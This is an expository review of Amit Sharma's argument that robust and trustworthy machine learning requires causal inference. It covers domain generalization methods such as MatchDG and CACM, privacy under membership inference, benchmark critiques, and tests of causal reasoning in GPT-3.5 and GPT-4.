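# Amit Sharma's argument that robust and trustworthy machine learning needs causality

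## What does Sharma claim, and what does he mean by robust and trustworthy?

Amit Sharma is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research India who works on causal inference, the study of how to tell from data what causes what. Since about 2020 he has argued that machine learning needs causal inference. A machine-learning model is a program that fits itself to examples and then predicts answers for new cases. Most such models use any pattern in the examples that improves prediction, including patterns that exist only because of how people gathered the examples. A model that relies on one of these accidental patterns fails when the pattern disappears. Sharma and his co-authors argue that knowledge of cause and effect lets people tell accidental patterns from lasting ones.

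Sharma earned his doctorate at Cornell University and spent 2015 to 2017 at Microsoft Research in New York, working with Jake Hofman and Duncan Watts. He says the key insight of his work is to treat algorithms as interventions, "just like a medical treatment or an economic policy", with measurable effects. He later co-led development of DoWhy, a free software library for causal inference.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, an early study by Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), shows how much a correlation can differ from a causal effect. It estimates how much traffic Amazon's product recommendations cause. Clicks on recommendations account for roughly 30 per cent of page views, but some of those views would have happened without them. A shopper who comes for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have already wanted a hat and would have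 searched for one. To exclude such clicks, the researchers searched the browsing logs of 2.1 million people for days when visits to one product jumped at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed nearly flat. Flat direct traffic implies steady demand for the recommended product, so extra clicks on it during the jump come from the recommendation. Dividing extra clicks by extra visits gave a causal click-through rate of about 3 per cent. From more than 4,000 products with such jumps, they estimated that at least 75 per cent of the clicks on "Customers who bought this also bought" links would have happened anyway. Strictly, this estimate applies only to Amazon and to shoppers who take part in sudden surges.

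### The basic terms in one example

Suppose engineers train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The training images come from two hospitals, and a third hospital then uses the classifier. Each hospital is a domain, meaning one source or setting of data. The third hospital has different machines and patients, so its images differ from the training images, which is called a distribution shift. If the classifier stays accurate there, it has achieved out-of-distribution generalization, which is the main thing Sharma means by "robust".

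Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, built almost exactly this case from three real collections of X-rays. They moved every image of one class downwards in the frame in the training hospitals, but left the test hospital's images unchanged. A model could then do well in training by relying on how low the lungs sit, but this would not help it in the test hospital. Height in the frame is a spurious attribute here because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not cause it. The causal features are the parts of the image that determine the label, such as the cloudy patches by which a radiologist recognizes pneumonia. The approach assumes that their relation to the label is the same in every hospital.

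A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) drew one for tasks of this kind in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*. Applied to the X-rays, the graph shows the patient determining the causal features, and the patient and hospital together determining the others, such as framing and contrast. Both sets of features produce the image, but only the causal features have an arrow to the label. The graph still allows for pneumonia causing the patches, because it separates the true condition, which nobody observes directly and which comes before the image, from the label, which a person assigns after looking at the image.

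From such a graph one can read off which variables must be statistically independent, by a rule known as d-separation. Write Y for the label, C for the causal features and D for the hospital. The graph then implies

P(Y | C, D) = P(Y | C).

Once the causal features C are known, knowing the hospital does not improve the prediction. A change of hospital would therefore not cause a classifier that used only C to fail.

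An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it. For example, sending the same patient to a different hospital is an intervention on D. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as the X-ray this patient would have had at the other hospital. A classifier that relies on causal features makes the same prediction for the actual and counterfactual X-rays, and Mahajan and his co-authors' matching method trains classifiers to do this.

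### Three claims of different strength

In 2020 Sharma opened an online session on causality and machine learning that he led for Microsoft Research. He told people who want models that work outside their training domains that "you need causal reasoning to make them robust", according to a transcript on the subtitle site VoiceTube. He was more cautious about privacy and about attacks that deliberately alter an input to fool a model, saying that causality "may play a role" there. Microsoft Research's *Big Ideas in Causality and Machine Learning* (2020), the written description of the session, makes a weaker claim about robustness than Sharma did. It states that models with causal knowledge "have the potential to generalize to unseen domains".

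Sharma and his colleague Emre Kıcıman gave another reason in Microsoft Research's *Foundations of causal inference and its impacts on machine learning webinar*. Models that rely on correlations often fail when people use them to make decisions, because those decisions change the correlations. For instance, if a hospital prioritizes patients whom a model flags as high-risk, those patients recover more often, and the link between the flag and a bad outcome weakens.

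By the end of 2021 the claim had widened. *Causal inference for machine learning* (2021), the abstract of a seminar that the Royal Statistical Society listed for 2 December, describes the reliability of models as a problem with three parts: whether a model generalizes to out-of-distribution data, whether it is fair to different groups, and whether anyone can explain its output. It says causality "can be useful for all these problems", but it also calls counterfactuals "essential" to explanation and causal graphs "fundamental" to understanding fairness.

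"Useful" and "essential" are different claims, and the statements mix three that need different evidence:

- Correlations explain many failures. One supports this by taking a model that failed and showing that it relied on a spurious attribute.
- Causal knowledge helps. This needs a comparison, in which a model built with causal knowledge keeps more of its accuracy under a shift than a similar model built without it.
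- Causal knowledge is necessary. Successes cannot establish this, however many there are, since some other method might have succeeded as well. It takes a proof, and one non-causal method that reliably held its accuracy across the same shifts would count heavily against it.

Sharma's spoken remark of 2020 makes the claim of necessity. Most of the written statements claim only that causality helps.

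In Sharma's work on classifiers, the engineer needs the causal knowledge, because the engineer draws or assumes a causal graph and builds its consequences into training. "Causal reasoning" has since come to mean something the model does as well. On his current homepage, Sharma describes himself as "focused on improving the reasoning abilities of AI systems" and writes that he still works on how causality "can help improve AI model reliability". In April 2026 he, Dominik Janzing, Zhijing Jin and Kun Zhang organized a seminar on causality and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Their programme, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Causality and Large Language Models* (2026), includes the question of how causal reasoning "may improve reliability of LLMs broadly". "Can help" and "may improve" are more tentative than the wording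 of 2020.

### What "trustworthy" covered before language models

"Trustworthy AI" is a keyword of the Dagstuhl seminar. The earlier work covered the same topics under the term "reliability", which included explanation, fairness and privacy as well as generalization.

Sharma used counterfactuals to explain models' decisions. A person refused a loan by a bank's model can learn little from a list of the model's parameters, but a good deal from hearing that a somewhat higher income would have changed the decision. Sharma lists *Explaining machine learning classifiers through diverse counterfactual explanations* (2020), written with Ramaravind Mothilal and Chenhao Tan, among his main publications, and he co-led the development of DiCE, the software library for producing such explanations. These counterfactuals describe how the model's output would change if an input changed. Working out whether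 the applicant can change that input, and what else would change with it, also requires causal knowledge of income, work and debt.

In the 2021 abstract, Sharma argued that common fairness measures fail unless they account for the causal process that produced the dataset. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants it lent to. A measure computed on those records can look equal for two groups while leaving out everyone the bank turned away. Recognizing this gap requires knowing how cases entered the data, and the data alone do not contain that information.

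Privacy is where the claim received a direct measurement. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, studied membership inference, an attack in which someone with access to a model guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. For a model trained on the records of HIV patients, a correct guess gives away a diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have already seen. Take an attacker who guesses "member" more often the smaller the model's error on a record, and let B be the largest possible error. The attacker's advantage, meaning the rate of correct "member" guesses minus the rate of false ones, comes out as

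advantage = (average error on new records − average error on training records) / B.

The bracketed term is the generalization gap. If a model does as well on new records as on old ones, this attacker gets no useful information from it. When the new records come from another hospital, an ordinary model's gap usually grows, but the best predictor that uses only causal features is the same at both hospitals.

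Tople and colleagues used this to prove that the attacker's worst-case advantage against a causal model is no greater than against a model free to use every feature. They also proved that, with equal noise, the causal model's differential privacy guarantee is at least as strong. Differential privacy is a technique that adds random noise so that no single record can change a model much. The theorems assume that the builders observe all the direct causes of the label and that the causes' relation to it never changes. Part of the causal model's benefit comes from having fewer features to choose from, which leaves less room to overfit whether or not those features are causes. The specifically causal part is that the best predictor stays the same when the population changes.

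The researchers generated data from four published networks whose causal structure is known. In one, the task was to predict an X-ray report. The neural network used all the variables, while the causal model used only the direct causes of the variable being predicted. When the new records came from the same population as the training data, the attack did no better than chance against either model once there were enough data. When the researchers altered the population, the attack's accuracy was up to 80 per cent against the neural network. Against the causal model it stayed below 60 per cent and fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance, as the amount of data grew. They also tried images of handwritten digits in which colour was correlated with the label in training, and this correlation was mostly reversed in the test data.

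| Data | Model | Prediction accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs network | True causes only | 79 | 50 |
| Sachs network | True causes and one non-cause | 75 | 52 |
| Sachs network | True causes and two non-causes | 68.8 | 61 |
| Sachs network | Neural network, all variables | 73 | 76 |
| Coloured digits, test set | Training for features stable across domains | 69 | 53 |
| Coloured digits, test set | Ordinary training | 16 | 66 |

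The rows for the Sachs network, one of the four, are the most informative because leakage rises step by step as the model includes more non-causes. The 80 per cent figure needs more caution because the members in that test came from one population and the non-members from another. An attacker could therefore succeed by telling the populations apart, which is easier than picking out one patient among similar patients.

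Two years later, Mahajan and colleagues found that improving generalization does not always improve privacy, although the formula seems to imply that it does. On rotated images of digits and clothes, they compared invariant risk minimization with a method that pairs images of the same class at random across domains. Tople and colleagues had used invariant risk minimization as their causal model for the coloured digits. The random pairing method was more accurate on unseen rotations but also leaked more. This happened because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold a prediction falls, while the attacker looks at the size of the error. A model can classify a new image correctly but with noticeably lower confidence than it has on its training images.

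Privacy was instead correlated with how fully a model had learned the stable features, which is Mahajan and colleagues' name for causal features. In an artificial dataset where they knew the stable feature, a model that used only that feature resisted the attack best, even under a mild shift where ordinary training gave higher accuracy. They also found that methods designed to learn stable features often do not fully learn them, which weakens the earlier choice of a stand-in for a causal model. They could not draw a conclusion about stable features in the pneumonia X-rays, because nobody has a reliable way to measure them in real images. The link between causal features and privacy therefore has good support in artificial data, where researchers know the causal features, but very little in hospital data.

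### Causality as the basis of trustworthy AI

Other researchers have since made the general claim more boldly than Sharma did. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) call the causal approach "essential" for balancing fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy and explainability. They call it "necessary" in a revised version for a leading machine-learning conference, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (2026). Zhijing Jin, one of Sharma's fellow organizers at Dagstuhl, co-wrote both papers.

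They treat each goal as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under some change. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, privacy when one person's record is added to or removed from the data, and robustness when the hospital changes. These requirements conflict if engineers impose them on every statistical link at once. For example, age may affect readmission to hospital through a patient's laboratory results, which a model may properly use, and through the type of insurance, which it should not use. Engineers can distinguish these routes with a causal graph, but not from a correlation with age alone.

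Binkyte and colleagues concede that purely statistical methods may be enough when there is a single goal and few possible changes. They argue that causality becomes necessary when several goals must be met at once. Their claim is narrower than Sharma's 2020 claim, which concerned robustness alone.

They illustrate the conflict with a single simulation of readmission data, which they designed to display it. The model that had the full causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge, trained across many hospitals, did better on the held-out hospital. They count this second method as "implicitly" causal, which makes the claim that causality is necessary harder to test. If training on varied data is already a form of causal knowledge, few successful methods could count as evidence against the claim.

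## Do causal constraints keep classifiers accurate when the data change?

A causal constraint is a condition that engineers add to a classifier's training to make it rely on causal features. Sharma and his co-authors have shown that the right constraint can keep a classifier much more accurate on image datasets that contain a strong, known spurious attribute. Researchers who tested on a wider range of datasets have mostly found that causal methods do no better than ordinary training, which only minimizes the average error on the training data.

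### A constraint that picks the wrong feature

A network makes its prediction from a representation, a set of numbers it computes from the input. One popular constraint requires this representation to be independent of the domain within each class. Among patients with pneumonia, for example, the representations should have the same distribution at every hospital. In their paper on causal matching, Mahajan and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier meets this requirement exactly and still fails.

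Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ = x_c + a and x₂ = a. The causal feature is x_c, and the label is 1 whenever x_c is at least 0. The value of a depends only on the domain. The model sees x₁ and x₂ but not x_c, whose values are spread evenly over these ranges:

| Domain | a | x_c, label 0 | x_c, label 1 | x₁, label 0 | x₁, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
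| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

For each label, x₁ has the same range in both training domains, so a model that uses only x₁ satisfies the constraint. One such model, which predicts 1 if x₁ ≥ 1.5, classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain it gets every 0 right but only a quarter of the 1s, for an overall accuracy of 62.5 per cent. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals x_c and gives the right answer in all three domains, but the constraint rules it out because the range of x_c within a class differs between the training domains. The same problem could arise if one hospital saw more severe pneumonia than another.

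### Matching images of the same object

The remedy that Mahajan and colleagues propose is to compare images of the same object, such as one patient, instead of whole classes. Two images of the same object from different domains should have the same representation. Training then minimizes

classification error + λ × (distance between the representations of matched images),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is needed because a model could satisfy the second by giving every image the same representation.

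Few patients have an X-ray at two hospitals, so the true pairs are usually unknown. An algorithm called MatchDG estimates them. It starts with random pairs of the same class from different domains and learns a representation that draws paired images together and pushes different classes apart. It then pairs each image with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain, and repeats the process before training the classifier. The method assumes that images of the same class have more similar causal features than images of different classes. In one experiment, handwritten digits were rotated by 30 and 45 degrees for training and by 0 and 90 degrees for testing. Ordinary training reached 59.7 per cent accuracy, MatchDG 69.7 per cent, and matching with the true pairs 80.4 per cent.

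The results on chest X-rays were mixed. The researchers used the three collections and the downward shift described earlier, training on two collections and testing on the third.

| Training method | RSNA (%) | ChexPert (%) | NIH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| CSD, which separates shared from domain-specific parameters | 58.6 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| MatchDG | 58.2 | 59.0 | 53.2 |
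| MatchDG with altered copies of images as known pairs | 64.3 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Ordinary training on the test collection itself | 73.8 | 66.5 | 59.9 |

The largest gain, from 55.1 to 64.3 per cent on RSNA, came from the version of MatchDG that also used altered copies of each image. MatchDG alone accounts for about three of those nine points. On ChexPert, both versions did slightly worse than ordinary training, while CSD and invariant risk minimization did better. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that variability among the training images may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

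### Different kinds of shift need different constraints

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked which constraint suits which dataset. They found that the answer depends on how a spurious attribute comes to be related to the label. They distinguish four cases, which X-rays can illustrate:

- **Independent.** The attribute has no relation to the label. Image contrast varies between scanners, for example, whatever the diagnosis.
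- **Causal.** The label causes the attribute, as when staff put a marker on every image diagnosed as pneumonia.
- **Confounded.** Something else affects both. Older patients might receive the diagnosis more often and also lie down for the scan more often.
- **Selected.** The label and the attribute both affect which cases enter the dataset, as when an archive keeps an image only if it shows pneumonia or came from a portable scanner.

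As before, let C be the causal features and Y the label, and let A be the attribute. We can use d-separation to work out whether C and A should be independent in each case. A path such as C → Y → A creates a statistical association between C and A, and holding Y fixed blocks the path. When two arrows point into the same variable, as in C → image ← A, the path is blocked unless that variable is held fixed. The path through the image is present and blocked in all four cases, so they differ only in their other paths.

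| Case | Other path from C to A | C and A independent overall? | C and A independent within each class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | C → Y → A | No | Yes |
| Confounded | C → Y ← age → A | Yes | No |
| Selected | C → Y → selection ← A | No | Yes |

In the selected case, the dataset contains only the examples that were kept. This amounts to holding "selection" fixed, which opens the path. Holding the label fixed blocks it again.

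No column has "yes" in every row. From this, Kaur and colleagues prove that any algorithm that always imposes the same independence constraint must fail on some dataset. They add that if the causal features vary between domains, as in the example with x₁ and x₂, engineers must apply the constraint separately within each domain.

The proof depends on the arrow from C to Y. In an appendix, the researchers reverse it for tasks in which the label causes the features, as when an illness causes patches on a lung. Requiring independence within each class, separately in each domain, is then correct in all four cases. One fixed constraint would therefore be valid for such tasks, so the impossibility result does not cover all classification tasks.

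### What the theorem shows to be necessary

The word "necessary" in the paper's title is based on another theorem. A predictor is risk-invariant if it has the same average error on every dataset that a causal graph allows. Kaur and colleagues prove that such a predictor must satisfy every independence that the causal features satisfy. If a predictor violates one, its output must depend on the attribute A as well as on C. One can then construct two datasets with the same relation between C and Y but different relations between A and Y, and the predictor's error will differ between them.

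The theorem assumes that C includes all the direct causes of the label, that C and A together produce the image, and that the relation between C and the label never changes. It covers every change the graph allows in the link between attribute and label, including extreme ones. A classifier that breaks a constraint can still do well at the next hospital if the link there is similar to the one in the training data.

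The theorem requires the finished predictor to have certain independences, but a model could acquire them without a causal graph, for instance from varied training data. So the theorem also doesn't show that engineers need such a graph. This result is weaker than what Sharma said in 2020, that robust models need causal reasoning.

Meeting the constraints does not guarantee success either, since a model can satisfy all of them and still use a spurious attribute that nobody recorded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, give sufficient conditions: the model uses only the causal features, it has the lowest possible error on the training domain, and the new domain contains no values of those features that were absent from training. Engineers cannot check the first condition directly. Mahajan and colleagues proved that no one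 can identify the causal features from data alone, even when the data record which object each image shows and include interventions on the domain.

A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but distinguishing the causal, confounded and selected cases generally requires human knowledge of how the dataset came about. Kaur and colleagues argue that this knowledge is much easier to obtain than a full causal graph.

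### Turning the constraint into a training penalty

Their algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), puts this into practice. A user states how each recorded attribute relates to the label, and CACM looks up the matching constraint. Given a full causal graph instead, it derives the constraint by d-separation. It then adds a penalty to ordinary training. For an attribute in the causal case, the penalty is

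λ × the sum of MMD( P(φ | A = a, Y = y), P(φ | A = a′, Y = y) ),

where φ is the representation and MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum runs over every class y and every pair of attribute values a and a′, separately in each domain. In a dataset called Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The penalty there makes the representations of waterbirds on land resemble those of waterbirds on water.

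Kaur and colleagues compared CACM with ordinary training and 14 other methods on digits, photographs of toys (the small NORB dataset) and Waterbirds. For Waterbirds, they reported accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model classified least accurately.

| What changes in the test | Ordinary training (%) | Best rival (%) | CACM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
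| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: viewing angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys: lighting and viewing angle | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds: background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM has a clear advantage only where the label is linked to colour, lighting or background in training. Where only rotation or viewing angle changes, several methods do equally well. On coloured and rotated digits, CACM's accuracy of 54.1 per cent is the highest of the methods compared, but guessing between the two classes would give 50 per cent. The highest achievable score was 75 per cent, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits.

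CACM also had more information than its rivals in some tests. With the digits and toys, it received the colour or lighting of each training image, while the other methods received only the domain. The fairest comparison is the bird test with changing backgrounds, where every method knew the background and CACM led by 84.5 to 78.5 per cent. In the appendix, the researchers gave the rivals the missing information in two further tests by using the attributes to define the domains. On an artificial dataset the best rival then reached 75.0 per cent, against 89.3 for CACM. On birds with changing weather some rivals improved and others got worse, and the best scored 57.7 per cent. (The appendix gives 84.5 for CACM there, but the main results give 70.5.)

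The choice of constraint mattered a lot on the images of toys. CACM scored 85.4 per cent with the right constraint for lighting, and between 72.7 and 79.7 per cent with three wrong ones. Even the worst of these beat ordinary training by seven points, so a good part of the gain seems to come from using the lighting labels at all. But when a wrong constraint was given more weight, accuracy fell below 40 per cent, while accuracy with the right constraint held steady as its weight increased.

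For all these results, the researchers chose settings such as λ using labelled images from the test distribution. Every method had this advantage, but a hospital installing a classifier would often have no such images. In their X-ray tests, Mahajan and colleagues chose settings from training data alone, and the gains were much less consistent.

### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the method of choosing settings affects accuracy. On coloured digits, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5 per cent when they chose settings using images from the test domain. When they used only the training domains, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training 52.0 per cent.

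Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets under equal conditions. No method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one point, whichever way they chose the settings. They credit ordinary training's strong results partly to larger networks, varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. These standard techniques improved accuracy on new domains without a causal graph.

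Kaur and colleagues reply that their theorem predicts uneven results, because each tested method applies the same approach to every dataset. This explains why no such method does best on every dataset, but not why ordinary training, which has no constraint, does about as well. One possible reason, which Galstyan and colleagues (2022) identify in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, is that many methods made representations independent of the domain across the training domains but not across new ones.

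The datasets may also be unsuitable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all of them except the coloured digits, a change of domain alters the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that on many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the new one. If spurious attributes were doing harm, the models that relied on them most would be more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate on the new one. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable benchmark must reverse the spurious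 correlation in the test data or make it much weaker.

Averages can hide such shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half the test set. Finding such groups by searching for them shows that these failures exist, but not that a causal constraint would prevent them.

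### Do causal features transfer better?

The most direct evidence against the claim comes from tabular data rather than images. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models trained only on features that influence the outcome with models trained on all available features, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate in both the original domain and the new one. Using only the causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy between domains. Causal machine-learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features".

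*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the features Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal features kept theirs. The theory guarantees stability only if the causes keep the same relation to the outcome, so the tests may have violated its central assumption. This defends the theorems but makes them less useful in practice, because an engineer who knows what causes an outcome still has to find out whether that relation will hold in the next domain. Discarding a stable non-causal feature also throws away useful information.

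How much causal constraints help therefore depends largely on how often real shifts weaken or reverse a correlation that a model relies on. Models do fail this way outside artificial datasets. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. They also describe a skin-cancer model that associated rulers with malignancy, because images with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. In cases like these, someone who knows about the rulers can choose a constraint that discourages the model from relying on them. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, nobody had identified a comparably strong spurious attribute to remove.

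### A stronger theorem about agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a stronger claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that any agent that makes nearly the best possible decision under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, however people built or trained it. This includes classifiers, which choose labels.

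The proof recovers that model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor must choose whether to treat a patient. Let g₀ be the unknown average benefit of treating under ordinary conditions, and g₁ the known benefit under an intervention that fixes every relevant condition. Now apply the intervention with probability p. A perfect agent changes its decision where the average benefit is zero:

p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₀ = 0.

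The value of p at which the decision changes therefore reveals g₀. Repeating this with many combinations of interventions recovers the causal graph and its probabilities for everything that affects the agent's goal. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may lack the weakest causal links. Richens and Everitt confirmed this pattern in 1,000 small simulated environments.

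The theorem also shows why training data may not be enough. Records of infection and fever might be equally consistent with infection causing fever or fever causing infection. The right decision for patients who take a fever-lowering drug depends on which is true, because the drug leaves the infection in place only if infection is the cause. An agent that decides well both with and without the drug must have learned which one causes the other.

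Richens and Everitt's proof makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable, including those it cannot observe, and it is told which shift has occurred. They point out that an unknown shift is harder to handle, so the same knowledge is necessary there too. They exclude tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment on the way to its goal, although a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to such tasks. Shifts caused by selection, one of the four cases that Kaur and colleagues consider, do not fit naturally into the framework.

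The theorem supports Sharma's argument that very broad robustness requires causal knowledge. The trained system must have that knowledge, but an engineer doesn't have to supply it. A classifier that only has to work in a few similar hospitals faces far fewer shifts than the theorem assumes. Richens and Everitt expect that a less complete causal model could be recovered from agents robust to a smaller set of shifts.

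## What did language models do to the argument?

Until the end of 2022, Sharma expected language models to do badly at causal questions. A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large collection of text, and ChatGPT had just made one available to the public. Sharma recalled in 2023 on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* that he had been "quite smug". He thought that causality requires data from interventions, and that language models learn only from observations. Then he asked ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it answered correctly. He suspected that the question was too common, so he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it was right again. He went through the causal relationships that his field usually discusses and found the accuracy "just astounding", since nobody had given the model a causal graph or a causal constraint.

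### The 2023 study

Sharma, Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and Chenhao Tan turned these trials into a study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Microsoft says a machine-learning journal published it in August 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. They asked the models which of two variables causes the other, what causal graph connects a longer list of variables, what would have happened under different circumstances, and whether an event was a necessary or a sufficient cause of an outcome.

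In the questions about pairs, the model saw only the variables' names, such as altitude and temperature, and had to choose the more likely direction of cause. Adding one line telling the model that it was an expert in causal reasoning raised accuracy by five percentage points. Some errors came from ambiguous questions. One answer about ozone and radiation counted as wrong, but the direction of that relation depends on whether the ozone is near the ground or in the stratosphere.

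The language models beat the best data-based methods on whole graphs, but Kıcıman stressed on the podcast that the two were doing different tasks. Data-based methods look for statistical independences in measurements, while language models draw on what people have already written about the variables. He did not expect a language model to find the causes of a phenomenon that nobody had studied or named.

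To test language models on necessary and sufficient causes, the researchers used short stories that their field had collected because simple definitions of "cause" fail on them. In one, Alice catches a ball that was heading towards a brick wall with a window behind it, and the question is whether she kept the window safe. A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Alice's catch was not necessary, because the wall would have stopped the ball if she had missed. A sufficient cause brings about the outcome whatever else happens. Her catch was sufficient, because once she has the ball, the window is safe even if the wall collapses. GPT-4 got about 86 per cent of these judgements right, while GPT-3.5 did poorly. Earlier methods needed a person to translate each story into formal logic first.

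Because such stories appear in textbooks, GPT-4 might have memorized the answers. The researchers tested whether the models had memorized the datasets and wrote new stories set in a laboratory, where Alice might drop a test tube. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories. They also deleted words from the questions to see which ones the answers depended on, since only deleting a key word should cause mistakes.

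The laboratory stories suggest that GPT-4 could apply the ideas of necessity and sufficiency to new situations. The results on pairs and graphs show less, because the researchers were deliberately asking for knowledge from the training text. Kıcıman said they could not tell how likely a model was to have memorized a particular fact. None of the tests required a model to discover an unknown cause from new data.

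### A new source of causal knowledge

In Sharma's work on classifiers, people supplied causal knowledge to models. Language models can also supply it to people. Algorithms that search data for causes often end with several graphs that fit equally well, and someone who knows the subject has to choose among them. Kıcıman told Microsoft Research that language models offered the first way to get this knowledge from a program. Sharma said that many causal analyses never happen because drawing the graph takes too much effort, and that a language model could draft one from a system's documentation. It could also suggest checks, such as testing a variable that cannot affect the outcome. If the analysis finds an effect, something is wrong.

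Kıcıman still made this case in March 2026, when his abstract for MIT LIDS's *AI4 Society Seminar* (2026) described language models as reducing the effort and error of causal analysis without replacing experts. Kaur and colleagues' method for classifiers needs someone to state how each attribute relates to the label. A language model could draft those statements, but the draft may contain mistakes that only an expert would notice. When the models explained how medical terms such as radiculopathy and lumbago were related, Sharma found the answers instructive but admitted that he and his colleagues, who were not doctors, "may be fooled".

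### Reasoning or repetition?

A theorem supported Sharma's first assumption by showing that observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. But *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that text can contain those assumptions, because people write down what they have learned about causes.

Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which wealth probably explains. In their toy model, three fair coins decide everything. The first makes a country wealthy or not. A wealthy country eats much chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does. Other countries have neither. Then

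P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2,

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4,

where "do" marks an intervention. Every country that eats much chocolate is wealthy, so half of them have many laureates. Sending chocolate to a country does not make it wealthy, so the rate stays at the overall figure of one quarter. The records of chocolate and prizes alone do not reveal this second number. Anyone who has also read that wealth explains both can work it out without an experiment.

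Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They call such models "causal parrots". They concede that much of the conjecture is nearly impossible to verify, and their own tests gave mixed results. GPT-3 correctly answered only 45 per cent of 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. After it was shown worked examples, it answered them all correctly. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong". Recall of facts cannot explain those answers, because the things are invented, but recall of how such chains usually work might.

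*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), challenges the inference that a passively trained model lacks causal ability. The researchers asked whether someone could become a scientist just by reading a textbook of past experiments. They trained an agent to imitate an expert's recorded actions in systems of five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. D never affected E in the training systems, but in the test systems E depended most strongly on D or on a chain of causes running through D. The agent ran its experiments, used the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward.

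Passive training had therefore taught the agent a method for finding causes, and the method worked on a cause absent from its training. This refutes the idea that training on a fixed record can produce only a store of facts. It does not refute the theorem, because the agent still had to intervene during the test. A language model with 70 billion parameters also generalized such strategies when its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations.

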